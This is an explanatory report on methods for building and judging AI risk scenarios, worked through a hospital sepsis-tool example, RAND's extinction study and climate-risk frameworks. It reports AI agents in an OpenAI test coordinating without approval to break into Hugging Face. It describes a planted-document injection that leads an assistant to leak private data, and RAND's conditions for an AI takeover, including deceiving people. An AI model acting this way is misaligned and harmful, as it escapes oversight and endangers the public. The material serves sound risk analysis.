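*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, starts each scenario with an actor (who attacks), a target (who suffers) and a vector (the type of attack). It takes these from existing lists where possible. For cyberattacks, the actors come from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure.

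These lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues keep the combinations that past attacks make credible and drop the unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. They then check that the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI could help an attacker: making attacks better, making more of them possible, or allowing attacks that nobody could carry out before. Cybersecurity experts review the selection.

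This method produces scenarios that other people can reproduce and compare. It would quickly lead to the falsified records scenario, with a criminal as the actor, a hospital as the target and a stolen password as the vector. It would not naturally lead to the other two sepsis scenarios, because neither involves an attacker. The pruning is also a little risky, because hobbyists leave defence targets alone partly for lack of skill, which a capable AI system might supply. Murray and colleagues keep a few novel scenarios, which helps, but someone still has to think of them. They intend the method for both misuse and loss of control over AI, but don't claim that it works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption.

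#### Searching the system's aspects

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) begin with the AI system's characteristics, which they call aspects. They divide these into four categories: what the system can do (capabilities), what it knows about (domain knowledge), what its inputs, settings and surroundings let it do (affordances), and the parts of life it can affect (impact domains). Each category branches into narrower ones, down to individual hazards.

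The analyst takes one aspect at a time and imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged. For the sepsis tool, an affordance might be its access to the hospital's ordering system. If the tool could prescribe antibiotics itself, a false alert could give a patient drugs they don't need as well as waste a nurse's time. The analyst also looks at pairs of aspects, since two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

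An AI system can do harm by failing at something people want, as when the sepsis tool misses a case, or by being very good at something. If the tool were right nearly every time, nurses might stop looking for sepsis themselves, and then a server failure one night could be deadly. Wisakanto and colleagues consider both kinds of hazard, and they think the second is harder to foresee and likely to cause the larger harms.

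The analyst turns a hazard into a chain by working forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant looks up answers in a collection of documents. An outsider plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the collection. Later, an ordinary question leads the assistant to retrieve the document, follow the instructions and send private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

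This search could find all three sepsis scenarios, but also many others. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming", which seems fair for a hospital with one safety officer. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less detail in exchange for breadth, because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

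#### Seven dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions. The last column of the table below applies them to a sepsis case that the tool misses.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Missed sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental | Accidental |
| Competency | AI that works too well or that fails | Fails |
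| Entity | Caused by people, AI or both | Both |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | One |
| Linearity | A direct path or one with feedback loops | Direct |
| Reach | Harms those involved or outsiders too | Those involved |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of one | Direct |

Chin applies the dimensions to six catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and war between countries racing to develop AI. For each risk, he also draws a flowchart from a hazard through an event to its consequences. The flowcharts are much less detailed than Murray and colleagues' chains. Each shows only one scenario, and the one for a sudden AI takeover follows a work of fiction. Chin acknowledges these limits.

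He chose the six risks because people already discuss them, so his approach is not a good way to discover unfamiliar ones. The dimensions are more useful for checking a finished list. For example, the three sepsis scenarios all follow a direct path and harm only the hospital's own patients. An analyst who notices this might add a chain in which false alerts lead to more antibiotic use, bacteria become resistant, and people who have never been to the hospital catch infections that are hard to treat.

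The methods aren't fully independent, because Chin took the idea of tracing pathways and the distinction between competence and failure from Wisakanto and colleagues. But they suit different jobs, so the hospital could work backward from the late antibiotics, go through possible attackers for the deliberate scenarios, and use Chin's dimensions to see what the list is missing.

### The missed case

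Suppose the hospital tuned the tool on its patients from the past three years and set the threshold at the same time. In January it takes over a transplant unit from another hospital. The chain could then run as follows:

1. A transplant patient gets an infection. Her drugs suppress her immune system, so she has hardly any fever.
2. Her score stays below the threshold, and no alert comes.
3. The nurse notices that she is drowsy but blames the painkillers.
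4. The night doctor sees the patients with alerts first and reaches her at six in the morning.
5. She gets antibiotics five hours later than she would have with an alert, and she dies.

The initiating event is the hospital's admission of a kind of patient for whom nobody has tested the tool, because that is where events depart from the plan. The infection is not the initiating event, since patients get infections all the time and the tool exists to deal with them. The old tuning and the old threshold are preconditions, meaning that they must already be in place for the chain to work but don't set anything off. In steps 3 and 4, people make ordinary decisions that would have been harmless if the score had been right. An analyst who wrote only about the software would leave out these decisions, although either person could have stopped the chain.

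Some history supports this chain. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's tool on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The tool scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, much worse than the company had reported. Guessing would achieve 50% and a perfect tool 100%. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich).

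Epic disputed the study. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who granted that the company's analysis wasn't wrong. He thought the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and that Epic's definition, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. So the result doesn't clearly show that the tool fails when the patients change. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores between 0.47 and 0.83 from other tests of the first version. A tool whose accuracy varies this much should be tested again whenever its patients change.

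The new version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients, is better. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had tuned it this way. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version, running silently in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

The differences between hospitals remained large, though. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The tool was also less accurate at the two sites that were solely specialist centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Taking over a transplant unit would make the invented hospital more like those two. But the study compared different hospitals, not one hospital before and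 after a change, so it makes the missed-case chain believable but doesn't show that it has happened.

It also revealed that the tool can miss cases even when the patient population stays the same. The new version isn't reliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, about 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the tool could not have warned anyone about them in time.

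### The ignored alert

Here the tool correctly flags a man recovering from bowel surgery, but the nurse has had false alerts all week and closes this one without going to see him. His blood pressure falls overnight, and the day team finds him in the morning.

The initiating event is closing the alert, and the precondition is that most alerts are false. The 2021 study had already found frequent false alarms. Between 13% and 26% of the patients the new version flagged during their stay had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Both ranges assume a threshold that catches 60% of cases. A hospital using the new version would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins in the next 12 hours, and nurses probably won't examine all of those patients with equal care.

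One remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. When Wong and colleagues simulated this, the number of alerts fell substantially, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate. The remedy also makes the ignored-alert chain worse if the nurse wrongly closes the first alert about the man recovering from surgery, because the tool then stays silent for most of the night while he gets sicker. The hospital could prevent this by ending the silence early if his score rises sharply. Analysts can easily overlook such a side effect unless they add the remedy to the chain and trace the events again.

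The 2026 study counted alerts but did not examine how nurses responded to them, and its design could not show whether the tool saves lives. It also counted only sepsis patients who eventually had laboratory cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed until he died would not have appeared as a case. The best data available therefore omit the worst outcomes of both the missed-case and the ignored-alert chains.

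### The falsified record

In this chain, a criminal wants to show the hospital what he can do before he demands money. He tricks a nurse into revealing her password, logs in to the records system and replaces several patients' heart rates and temperatures with normal ones. The sepsis tool uses these values, so its scores stay low. One of these patients has sepsis and gets antibiotics hours late.

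The validation studies examined accuracy and alerts, not tampering, so they provide no evidence for this chain. The chain resembles Wisakanto and colleagues' example of the planted document, because in both an outsider puts false information where an AI system will treat it as genuine. That similarity makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often anyone would attempt it.

The analyst should also ask what the AI contributes. The false chart would mislead a doctor even without a prediction tool. The tool makes a difference only if staff depend on it, for example if they no longer check patients with low scores. If they don't depend on it, the scenario is about the security of medical records, and the hospital should treat it that way.

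### Marking the barriers

For each barrier, the analyst should name a particular action or device and say how the hospital would notice that it had failed. Listing "staff vigilance" isn't enough, because nobody can check whether it is working.

| Chain | Barrier | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed case | Someone compares alerts with actual sepsis cases every three months | The last comparison dates from before the transplant unit arrived |
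| Missed case | A nurse measures blood pressure and temperature every four hours | The chart has gaps at night |
| Ignored alert | A nurse examines the patient after each alert | Nurses close alerts within seconds and record no visit |
| Ignored alert | A second nurse reviews the closed alerts | The list of unreviewed alerts keeps growing |
| Falsified record | Logging in requires a code as well as a password | Some accounts still work with the password alone |
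| Falsified record | Software compares the record with the bedside monitor | Nobody follows up when the two differ |

Comparing the three chains shows that a nurse who regularly examines the patients could stop any one of the chains. Regular checks that don't depend on the score may therefore be a better investment than a more accurate tool. But on a night with too few nurses, all three chains are more likely to end in harm to the patient.

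### When to stop splitting steps

An analyst could divide "the nurse ignores the alert" into smaller steps by asking whether she sees it, reads it, believes it, remembers it and finds time to act. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, and each is a place to look for a remedy. Murray and colleagues also note that most tests of AI measure narrow skills, which are easier to match to narrow steps.

But they think splitting a step makes the estimates less accurate. An expert who estimates how often nurses fail to act on alerts draws on everything they know about hospitals, including reasons that no analyst wrote down. Once the analyst splits the step, the estimates leave out those other reasons. Several experts may also imagine different situations for each smaller step, so their combined estimates may describe something that could never happen. Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues'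 paper also worried that a very detailed chain looks more accurate than its evidence allows.

Murray and colleagues therefore split a step only until an expert can estimate it and the chain includes each way in which AI could affect it. They leave out steps that aren't needed for the harm to occur. For example, the criminal might delete the log of his changes, which would help him escape, but the patient would be harmed anyway. They also avoid counting one failure twice, as the hospital would if it listed "the nurse is tired of alerts" and "the nurse closes the alert" as separate things that must go wrong. They usually stop splitting a step when there are data on its result but not on what happens inside it.

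That last rule means the nurse's step should be "nobody examines the patient within an hour". The hospital's records can show whether anyone examined the patient within an hour of the alert, but not whether the nurse read the message and doubted it or never noticed it. If the hospital later interviews its nurses and finds that most never see the alerts, it will have a reason to split the step.

### Who writes the scenarios

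Specialists write most of the scenarios in the methods described here. Murray and colleagues had a field expert review each of their scenarios in full. To test whether such reviews work, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer, and noticing a missing scenario is harder than objecting to a wrong number.

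People who use an AI system, or whose lives depend on it, can help identify missing hazards, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend consulting them as well as experts. In the hospital, a night nurse would probably mention the ignored alert first, while the software company might not think of it because the tool worked as intended. Patients may know less about the tool, but they know how long they waited for someone to come.

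Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest using language models to propose hazards, as long as people sort through the results. The research that Jackson and colleagues review is mostly about a different task, using language models in place of experts to estimate probabilities. In one of those studies, the models favoured situations that are well represented in their training data, and different models gave inconsistent answers. The same problems seem likely when they suggest scenarios, so a language model may readily propose hackers and biased data but miss the transplant unit that arrived in January. It can still help the hospital add to its list, but the list may be incomplete even when the model stops producing new hazards.

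## What makes a risk scenario realistic?

Once the hospital has written its three chains, it has to decide how seriously to take each one. Researchers who study scenarios usually ask whether a scenario is plausible. *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) treats plausibility as a necessary but insufficient standard for scenarios about new technologies, and finds no consensus on what it means or how to apply it.

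*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) defines a scenario as plausible enough when it has sufficient evidence to count as "occurrable". The paper lists signs to look for and illustrates them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. It also distinguishes plausibility from consistency and desirability. A scenario can be free of contradictions, or describe a future that everyone wants, without any evidence that it could happen.

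### Seven tests for a causal chain

#### Every step follows from the one before

In the missed-case chain, the low score explains why no alert comes, and the missing alert explains why the doctor is late.

In one scenario, a water company gives its staff an AI assistant for writing emails, and two months later the assistant shuts down the pumps. Nothing in the scenario connects the assistant to the pumps. The analyst could supply the missing steps by adding that the assistant can read the engineers' mail, that one engineer once emailed a colleague the password for the pump controls, and that the controls accept logins from the office network. The company can check each of these steps. If the controls don't accept logins from the office network, the analyst can drop the scenario.

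#### The actors have the means and a motive

In a realistic scenario, the attacker has a motive as well as the means. The criminal who falsifies the hospital's records has a nurse's password and expects the hospital to pay him. He could use the same password to change one patient's recorded temperature by tiny amounts over a year, so that the nurses slowly lost faith in the sepsis tool, but he would be risking prison for nothing. Capability tests cannot measure motive, and Touzet and colleagues warn that analyses based on AI capabilities often miss how attackers behave.

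A scenario should also give a reason for the actions of people who cause harm by accident. For example, a nurse might close an alert because she has had false ones all week. If the AI system itself takes the harmful action, the analyst should point to something in its training or instructions that could lead to it, such as a reward for high test scores regardless of how the system achieves them.

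#### Existing barriers are present and respond

In one imaginable scenario, fake videos show a bank's director admitting that the money is gone, customers withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses by evening. This scenario is unrealistic in a country where the bank can deny the videos, the central bank can offer a loan, and customers know that the state insures their deposits, because it leaves out all three barriers.

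In a better version, the bank denies the videos within an hour, but people keep sharing them. Most households leave their insured savings where they are, but companies with more than the insured amount move their money, and the bank needs an emergency loan. The harm is smaller, but the bank can learn from this version that it should call its business customers first. A realistic scenario has to include the barriers and explain what happens to each, whether or not they succeed.

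#### Each step has a precedent or a measurement

The ignored-alert chain depends on nurses getting mostly false alerts, which Wong and colleagues measured. The falsified-record chain is weaker. Until the hospital finds a case in which an attacker changed patients' temperatures instead of locking the files, the analyst should label that step as an assumption.

It would be too strict to demand a precedent for the whole chain, because no accident has one the first time it happens.

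#### The timing and scale fit

In the missed case, the tool has to misclassify the patient about 20 times in a row, once every 15 minutes for five hours. Such a long run of errors is believable because she has hardly any fever throughout. If a nurse takes measurements every four hours, at least one of those checks also falls within the delay. The chain can explain why that check fails too, since the nurse notices that the patient is drowsy but attributes it to the painkillers.

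A scenario in which the city's housing system makes 10,000 families homeless in its first month is unrealistic if the city gets only 200 applications a week. The system could refuse at most about 900 families in that month, and few of them would have lost their homes yet.

#### Detail does not outrun evidence

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, although psychologists have found in experiments that added detail can make a story more convincing. For example, a power company might have good evidence that criminals email its staff to obtain passwords, but it is unlikely to have evidence that six former students will email a particular employee in accounts on a particular day in March.

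One way to test a detail is to delete it and see whether the chain still works. The missed case needs the transplant unit, which explains why the score is wrong, but it doesn't need to begin in January.

#### The AI system makes a difference

An analyst can see what an AI system contributes to a scenario by working through the scenario again without it. The risk in this second version is the **baseline risk**, and any risk the system adds is the **uplift**. Without the sepsis tool, the night doctor would have seen patients in a different order and might have reached the transplant patient at 2 a.m. instead of 6 a.m. But if a burglar asks a chatbot how to force a window, then uses the same method he has already used on a dozen others, the chatbot provides no uplift.

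In the city's housing case, the system learned its skew from caseworkers, who might have refused the same family without it. To check whether the system made refusals more likely, the city would have to compare refusal rates in that district before and after introducing it. If the rates are the same, the system may only be repeating an older injustice, and switching it off would not help the family.

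A scenario is wrong if it needs 10,000 applications when there are only 900. Including one step that nobody has ever seen is a less serious failure, because the scenario may still be right. If the harm is severe, such a scenario is worth keeping with the weak step marked.

### Why readers believe weak scenarios

People tend to believe a scenario because it is coherent and resembles things they already know, and most don't check it against a list of tests. In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) drew on narrative theory, linguistics, psychology and the philosophy of science to examine how users judge scenarios, and tested some of her hypotheses in an experiment. She argues that these judgements vary with the method used to make the scenario. The same sepsis chain might therefore seem more or less plausible as a story than as a diagram, even with identical evidence.

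*Mere Plausibility Enhances Comprehension* (Abendroth and Richter, 2021) cites earlier research in which readers judged statements by simple rules of thumb, such as whether a statement fit what they already knew or believed. This test is often sensible, since a doctor who finds the missed case believable may have seen one like it. But she might reject another causal chain only because she has never seen anything similar, and many failures of a new technology will be unfamiliar to everyone.

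Readers also trust familiar sources. Braunreiter (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, found that executives at Swiss energy utilities often rely on a limited set of scenarios, even though they can choose among scenarios from universities, companies and campaign groups. They tend to choose scenarios from organisations they know, in a style of report they are used to. This partly defeats the purpose of having many scenarios, which is to consider a broad range of futures.

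Derbyshire interprets his experiment as supporting a suggestion by Glette-Iversen and colleagues that a judgement of plausibility combines likelihood with an opinion about the knowledge behind it. The hospital would benefit from asking each reviewer separately how likely a step is and what that answer is based on. An answer of "very likely" should count for more if the reviewer saw the step happen twice last year than if it just sounds right to them.

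Ramírez and Selin argue that treating plausibility and probability as alternatives helped divide scenario planners into separate schools, though they call their own proposals tentative.

### RAND's study of human extinction

Working backward from a harm can also serve as a test, if the analyst asks what would have to be true for the harm to happen. RAND did this in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

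His team of three started out as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and they asked whether an AI system could cause it, not whether it would try. They examined three dangers that people often see as threats to the species: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

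The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the danger
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to continue without people once society began to collapse

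The team thought an attempt would fail if any of these four requirements were missing. In a fault tree, they would belong under an AND gate, and people can watch for each one. But multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake, because the requirements aren't independent. An AI system that could persuade people to help might also persuade them to hand over the physical controls. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

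Choosing such an extreme outcome also leaves out many lesser disasters, which may not depend on all four requirements. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's finding that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access and authority.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system already in control of humanity would have other ways to kill everyone, and billions of years to do it. This is a fair criticism of a search limited to three dangers, since the easiest route might be a fourth. However, the objection assumes that people would never regain control. The main question is then whether an AI system could take and keep control, which the objection doesn't settle.

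### How near misses supply evidence

Smaller events can provide evidence for individual steps in a scenario, even when the final outcome is human extinction, which nobody could observe and then use to revise the estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used reactor incidents in this way for decades. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues recommended that it analyse real incidents with the methods of the *Reactor Safety Study*, and an inquiry after Three Mile Island called for systematic study of operating experience. The NRC then set up a programme to look for **precursors**, events that could have led to reactor core damage if more had gone wrong.

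The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plant operators report certain events to the regulator. A contractor fully reviews 100 to 200 reports a year, and the first screening removes about 85% of all reports. For events that need a detailed analysis, NRC staff adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened and calculate the probability of core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

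The hospital's event tree for a power failure can illustrate the calculation. Once the grid is down, patients come to harm only if the backup supply, the batteries and the nurses all fail, which has a probability of

$$0.03 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00003$$

One night the grid does go down and the generator doesn't start, but the batteries work and everyone is fine. The backup's failure is now a fact, so its probability becomes 1:

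$$1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

This would narrowly qualify as a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. The batteries worked that night, but the calculation uses their usual failure rate because the hospital wants to know how close it came to disaster.

The NRC does a similar calculation for faults that had no consequences at the time. In one of its examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. During that month, the plant's other generator was out of service for five days of maintenance. If the plant had lost outside power on one of those days, neither generator would have worked. This problem is realistic, as the NRC found faulty emergency generators at several plants in the spring of 2024.

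Precursors can be evidence that barriers work as well as evidence that they fail. In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and operators cut off the emergency supply by mistake. A relief valve then opened and did not close properly, much as at Three Mile Island. This time the operators closed another valve to stop the leak and restored the emergency supply. The NRC put the probability of core damage at about one in 100. The event confirmed that relief valves can stick and that operators make mistakes under pressure, but it also showed that operators can recover from both problems.

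Meltdowns are so rare that they provide little evidence about any single step. Precursors are much more common, and the NRC documented 138 in one ten-year period. The most recent significant precursor on its 2024 list is from 2002. The NRC still runs its precursor programme and published the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

Jackson and colleagues describe statistical models that could update AI risk estimates in a similar way, using incidents, capability tests and deliberate attacks by testers. The NRC already has a model of each plant before anything goes wrong, so its analysts can see which barriers remained after an incident. An AI developer that hasn't written out its causal chains may be unable to say how close an incident came to causing greater harm.

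### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks with little human help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day attack that the agents coordinated without approval on a shared message board. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack.

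Analysts can use the incident to check part of a chain that leads from AI agents to serious harm.

| Step | Evidence from the incident |
|---|---|
| Agents in a test do things their developer did not approve | Observed |
| Agents coordinate with one another without approval | Observed |
| Agents break into a real company's systems | Observed |
| Agents do the same in ordinary use, outside a test | Untested |
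| Agents keep their access when people try to remove it | Untested |
| Agents use that access to injure people or cut off essential services | Untested |

An analyst can now cite an event for the first three steps instead of assuming them. But one event shows only that a step can happen. To estimate how often it happens, the analyst would also need to know how many similar tests ended without a break-in.

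The incident also provides little evidence about extinction. It bears most directly on one of RAND's four requirements, control over outside systems, but breaking into a technology company is far from controlling nuclear weapons. It provides no evidence that an AI system could keep operating without people.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. "Warning shot" seems fair, because three steps of a worrying chain occurred together. Whether it is the last depends on the untested steps, and nobody can model those the way the NRC models reactors.

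The cause of the agents' behaviour will affect how much other developers can learn from it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants them to look for the cause in the agents' training and check whether the developer's remedies would address it, which could take weeks or months. If one unusual training run caused the behaviour, the incident is weaker evidence about other companies' agents, but if ordinary training to solve hard tasks caused it, it is much more plausible that agents would do the same outside a test.

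## How do hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response combine, and how do risks interact?

Two hospitals could write the same missed-case chain for the sepsis tool and still face very different risks. A ward with six nurses at night will catch more of the tool's mistakes than a ward with two, and a hospital without a transplant unit has fewer patients the tool is likely to miss. Climate researchers have a standard way to describe such differences, and legal scholars and philosophers have recently applied it to AI.

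### The climate-risk model

The IPCC attributes climate risk to three **determinants**, all of which must be present: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a heatwave, the hazard is the heat, exposure is the presence of people and things within its reach, and vulnerability is whatever makes them more likely to be harmed, such as illness or a badly ventilated home. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) point out in *AI-Related Risk* that there is no risk if nobody is within reach of the hazard, or if it cannot hurt the people who are.

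*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) advises IPCC authors not to write "flood risk" when they have studied only how often and how badly rivers flood. Such a study leaves out who lives near the river and what kind of houses they live in. The risk could fall even as floods become more frequent, if enough people move to higher ground.

The same guidance warns that the three determinants don't generally fit risks that come from people's responses to climate change. For example, an investor can lose money on a new low-carbon technology even if no storm or drought contributes to the loss.

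*A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) added **response** to hazard, exposure and vulnerability as a fourth determinant of risk. Researchers had long treated the ability to respond as part of vulnerability. Simpson and colleagues separate the two because decision-makers can choose how to respond, including by doing nothing, and their choice can make matters worse. A farmer who irrigates a field against the heat is responding to the risk directly. A response to something else can also change the risk, as when farmers grow crops for fuel on land that used to produce food.

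Each determinant consists of **drivers**. For example, temperature is a driver of hazard, and income is a driver of vulnerability. The simplest assessment in the framework covers one driver for each determinant. A fuller one covers several drivers and how they affect each other, and the most complex one also includes other risks, each with its own drivers.

A simple assessment of the railways in the 2018 European heatwave would cover the extreme heat, how much of it the rails could withstand, how long they were exposed, and the restrictions on shipping, which might otherwise have carried some of the freight. It would leave out the fires in Greece, where more than 100 people died. Strong winds, drought and heat combined there, and an early spring had produced extra vegetation that dried out the soil. The authorities also coordinated the evacuation badly.

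Interactions can also reduce a risk. That same summer, rain in southern Europe brought good harvests, which partly offset crop losses further north and kept food prices steadier.

### Aggregate, compounding and cascading interactions

Simpson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interaction, which can occur between drivers or between whole risks. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) applies the same three to AI.

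| Interaction | Definition | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Drivers arise independently and add to the same risk | A worker faces heat both because the job is outdoors and because it is in the tropics | A tool has biased training data, and a programmer has also made a coding mistake |
| Compounding | Drivers have a particular effect in combination, because one acts on the other or each acts on the other | Heat and drought occur together and make each other's damage worse | The training data represent some groups poorly, and the model fits those data too closely |
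| Cascading | One driver or risk triggers others, which may trigger more | Drought kills trees, which feed wildfires, which lead to landslides | A tool shuts people out of education, which harms equality and then the legitimacy of democracy |

Drivers of risk aggregate, rather than compound, when their separate effects add up. Suppose a court uses a tool that scores defendants, outdated records give 20 defendants in 1,000 a wrongly high score, and a coding mistake does the same to 10 others. The total is 30, and correcting the code removes exactly 10, whatever happens to the records.

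Without the coding mistake, outdated records still produce 20 wrong scores. If the tool shows the reasons for each score, defence lawyers spot the outdated records and get 15 of the scores corrected, leaving 5. If the tool hides its reasons, the lawyers get only 2 corrected, leaving 18. Hiding the reasons adds 13 wrong scores when the records are outdated but none when they are accurate, so outdated records and hidden reasons compound each other.

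Aggregate and compounding risks are easy to confuse in practice. Novelli and colleagues describe an AI system that misdiagnoses skin cancer because of bias, in a country whose outdated liability law leaves it unclear who is responsible. They first call this an aggregate interaction, then write that the risks compound. Either could be right. The risks aggregate if patients get a wrong diagnosis and later also struggle to win compensation. They compound if hospitals are slow to correct the tool because nobody can sue them, in which case a better liability law would also prevent some of the misdiagnoses.

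Whole risks interact in the same ways. Carbon Brief's *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* gives the example of a tropical storm during the Covid-19 pandemic, when evacuation centres protected people from the storm but could also spread the disease.

During Cape Town's drought of 2015 to 2018, a response created a new risk. As the city came close to running out of water, richer households paid for private supplies. This protected them but threatened the city's income from water bills when the city expected fewer tourists. Simpson and colleagues report that the city's planning scenarios had not considered this combination. A scenario that ended with residents finding other sources of water would have made the response look successful, because it would have left out the threat to the city's income.

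### A tool that predicts reoffending

While legislators were still finishing the European Union's AI Act, Novelli and colleagues objected that the draft sorted AI systems mainly by field of use. They proposed that regulators assess particular scenarios instead. Their main example, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, is an illustration and uses no data from a real court.

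When a court uses a tool to predict reoffending, the hazard drivers are the tool's opacity, its unreliability, poor or misused training data, and doubts about whether it measures what it should. For instance, it could predict arrests when the court wants to know about crimes. If these drivers compound, the tool may consistently overestimate reoffending in some ethnic or social groups. If people in the court can see how the tool reaches its scores, they have a better chance to notice and correct the bad data.

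Exposure includes the defendants and legal principles such as equality, the right to a defence, and punishing people only for what they are guilty of. Protecting one principle can harm another. If the designers make the tool fairer by restricting it to data they consider unbiased, it may ignore a defendant's efforts to reform, which a judge should consider.

Poverty, ethnicity and lack of education can each make a defendant more vulnerable, and more so in combination. Novelli and colleagues also count judges and lawyers who don't understand data as a source of vulnerability, because they may misread a score or trust it too much. Vulnerability and hazard compound each other, since a biased tool does more damage where the groups it is biased against already face discrimination.

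Existing responses might include human oversight, data quality standards and bias checks. A rule could also prohibit the use of postcodes in the tool, because they may help predict crime but can act as a proxy for ethnicity or social background.

Other kinds of risk, which Novelli and colleagues call **extrinsic risks**, interact with these four determinants. For this case, they list compliance, liability and economic risk. If a wrong prediction keeps someone in prison too long, the tool's developer or the court may face a lawsuit. Enough lawsuits could discourage investment in such tools, including better ones. Unclear liability rules also raise the risk to defendants, who may have nobody to hold responsible.

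Regulation can add **ancillary risks**. Strict requirements may keep new companies out of the market. A ban removes whatever benefit the tool had, and the courts would have to replace it with something that might be worse. A legislator who wants to ban the tool should therefore compare it with judges working unaided, who also make mistakes and may be biased against the same groups.

Novelli and colleagues derive the likelihood of harm from the hazard and the response, and its severity from the hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They then use a matrix to assign a risk category. Their division of the factors is too neat, because vulnerability can also affect likelihood and the response can also affect severity. For example, judges' misunderstanding of a score counts as vulnerability, but it makes a wrongful detention more likely. A quick appeal, which is a response, makes the detention less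 severe by shortening it.

### The same software in three courts

The model's advantage is easiest to see when the software stays the same. Suppose three courts each judge 1,000 defendants a year with identical copies of the tool, which gives 40 people in each court a wrongly high score.

| Court | Local conditions | People wrongly detained |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lawyers have time to check the records and get 30 scores corrected | 10 |
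| B | Most defendants are poor and share a few overworked lawyers, who get 5 scores corrected | 35 |
| C | The lawyers are as busy as in court B, but judges may use scores only to offer job training | 0 |

A laboratory test of the tool would give the same error rate for all three courts. The difference between courts A and B comes from vulnerability, and the difference between B and C comes from a response, the rule about how judges may use the score. Court B could adopt that rule without waiting for the developer to improve the tool.

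The hazard can also change without any change to the code. If the police start recording minor offences more thoroughly in one district, defendants from that district will get higher scores, even if they behave no differently from before.

This is the main argument for assessing scenarios rather than products. A regulator who treats all three courts alike will either burden court C for no reason or do too little about court B. But the local details take work to collect, and the tool's developer may not know them.

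### Different reasons for being risky

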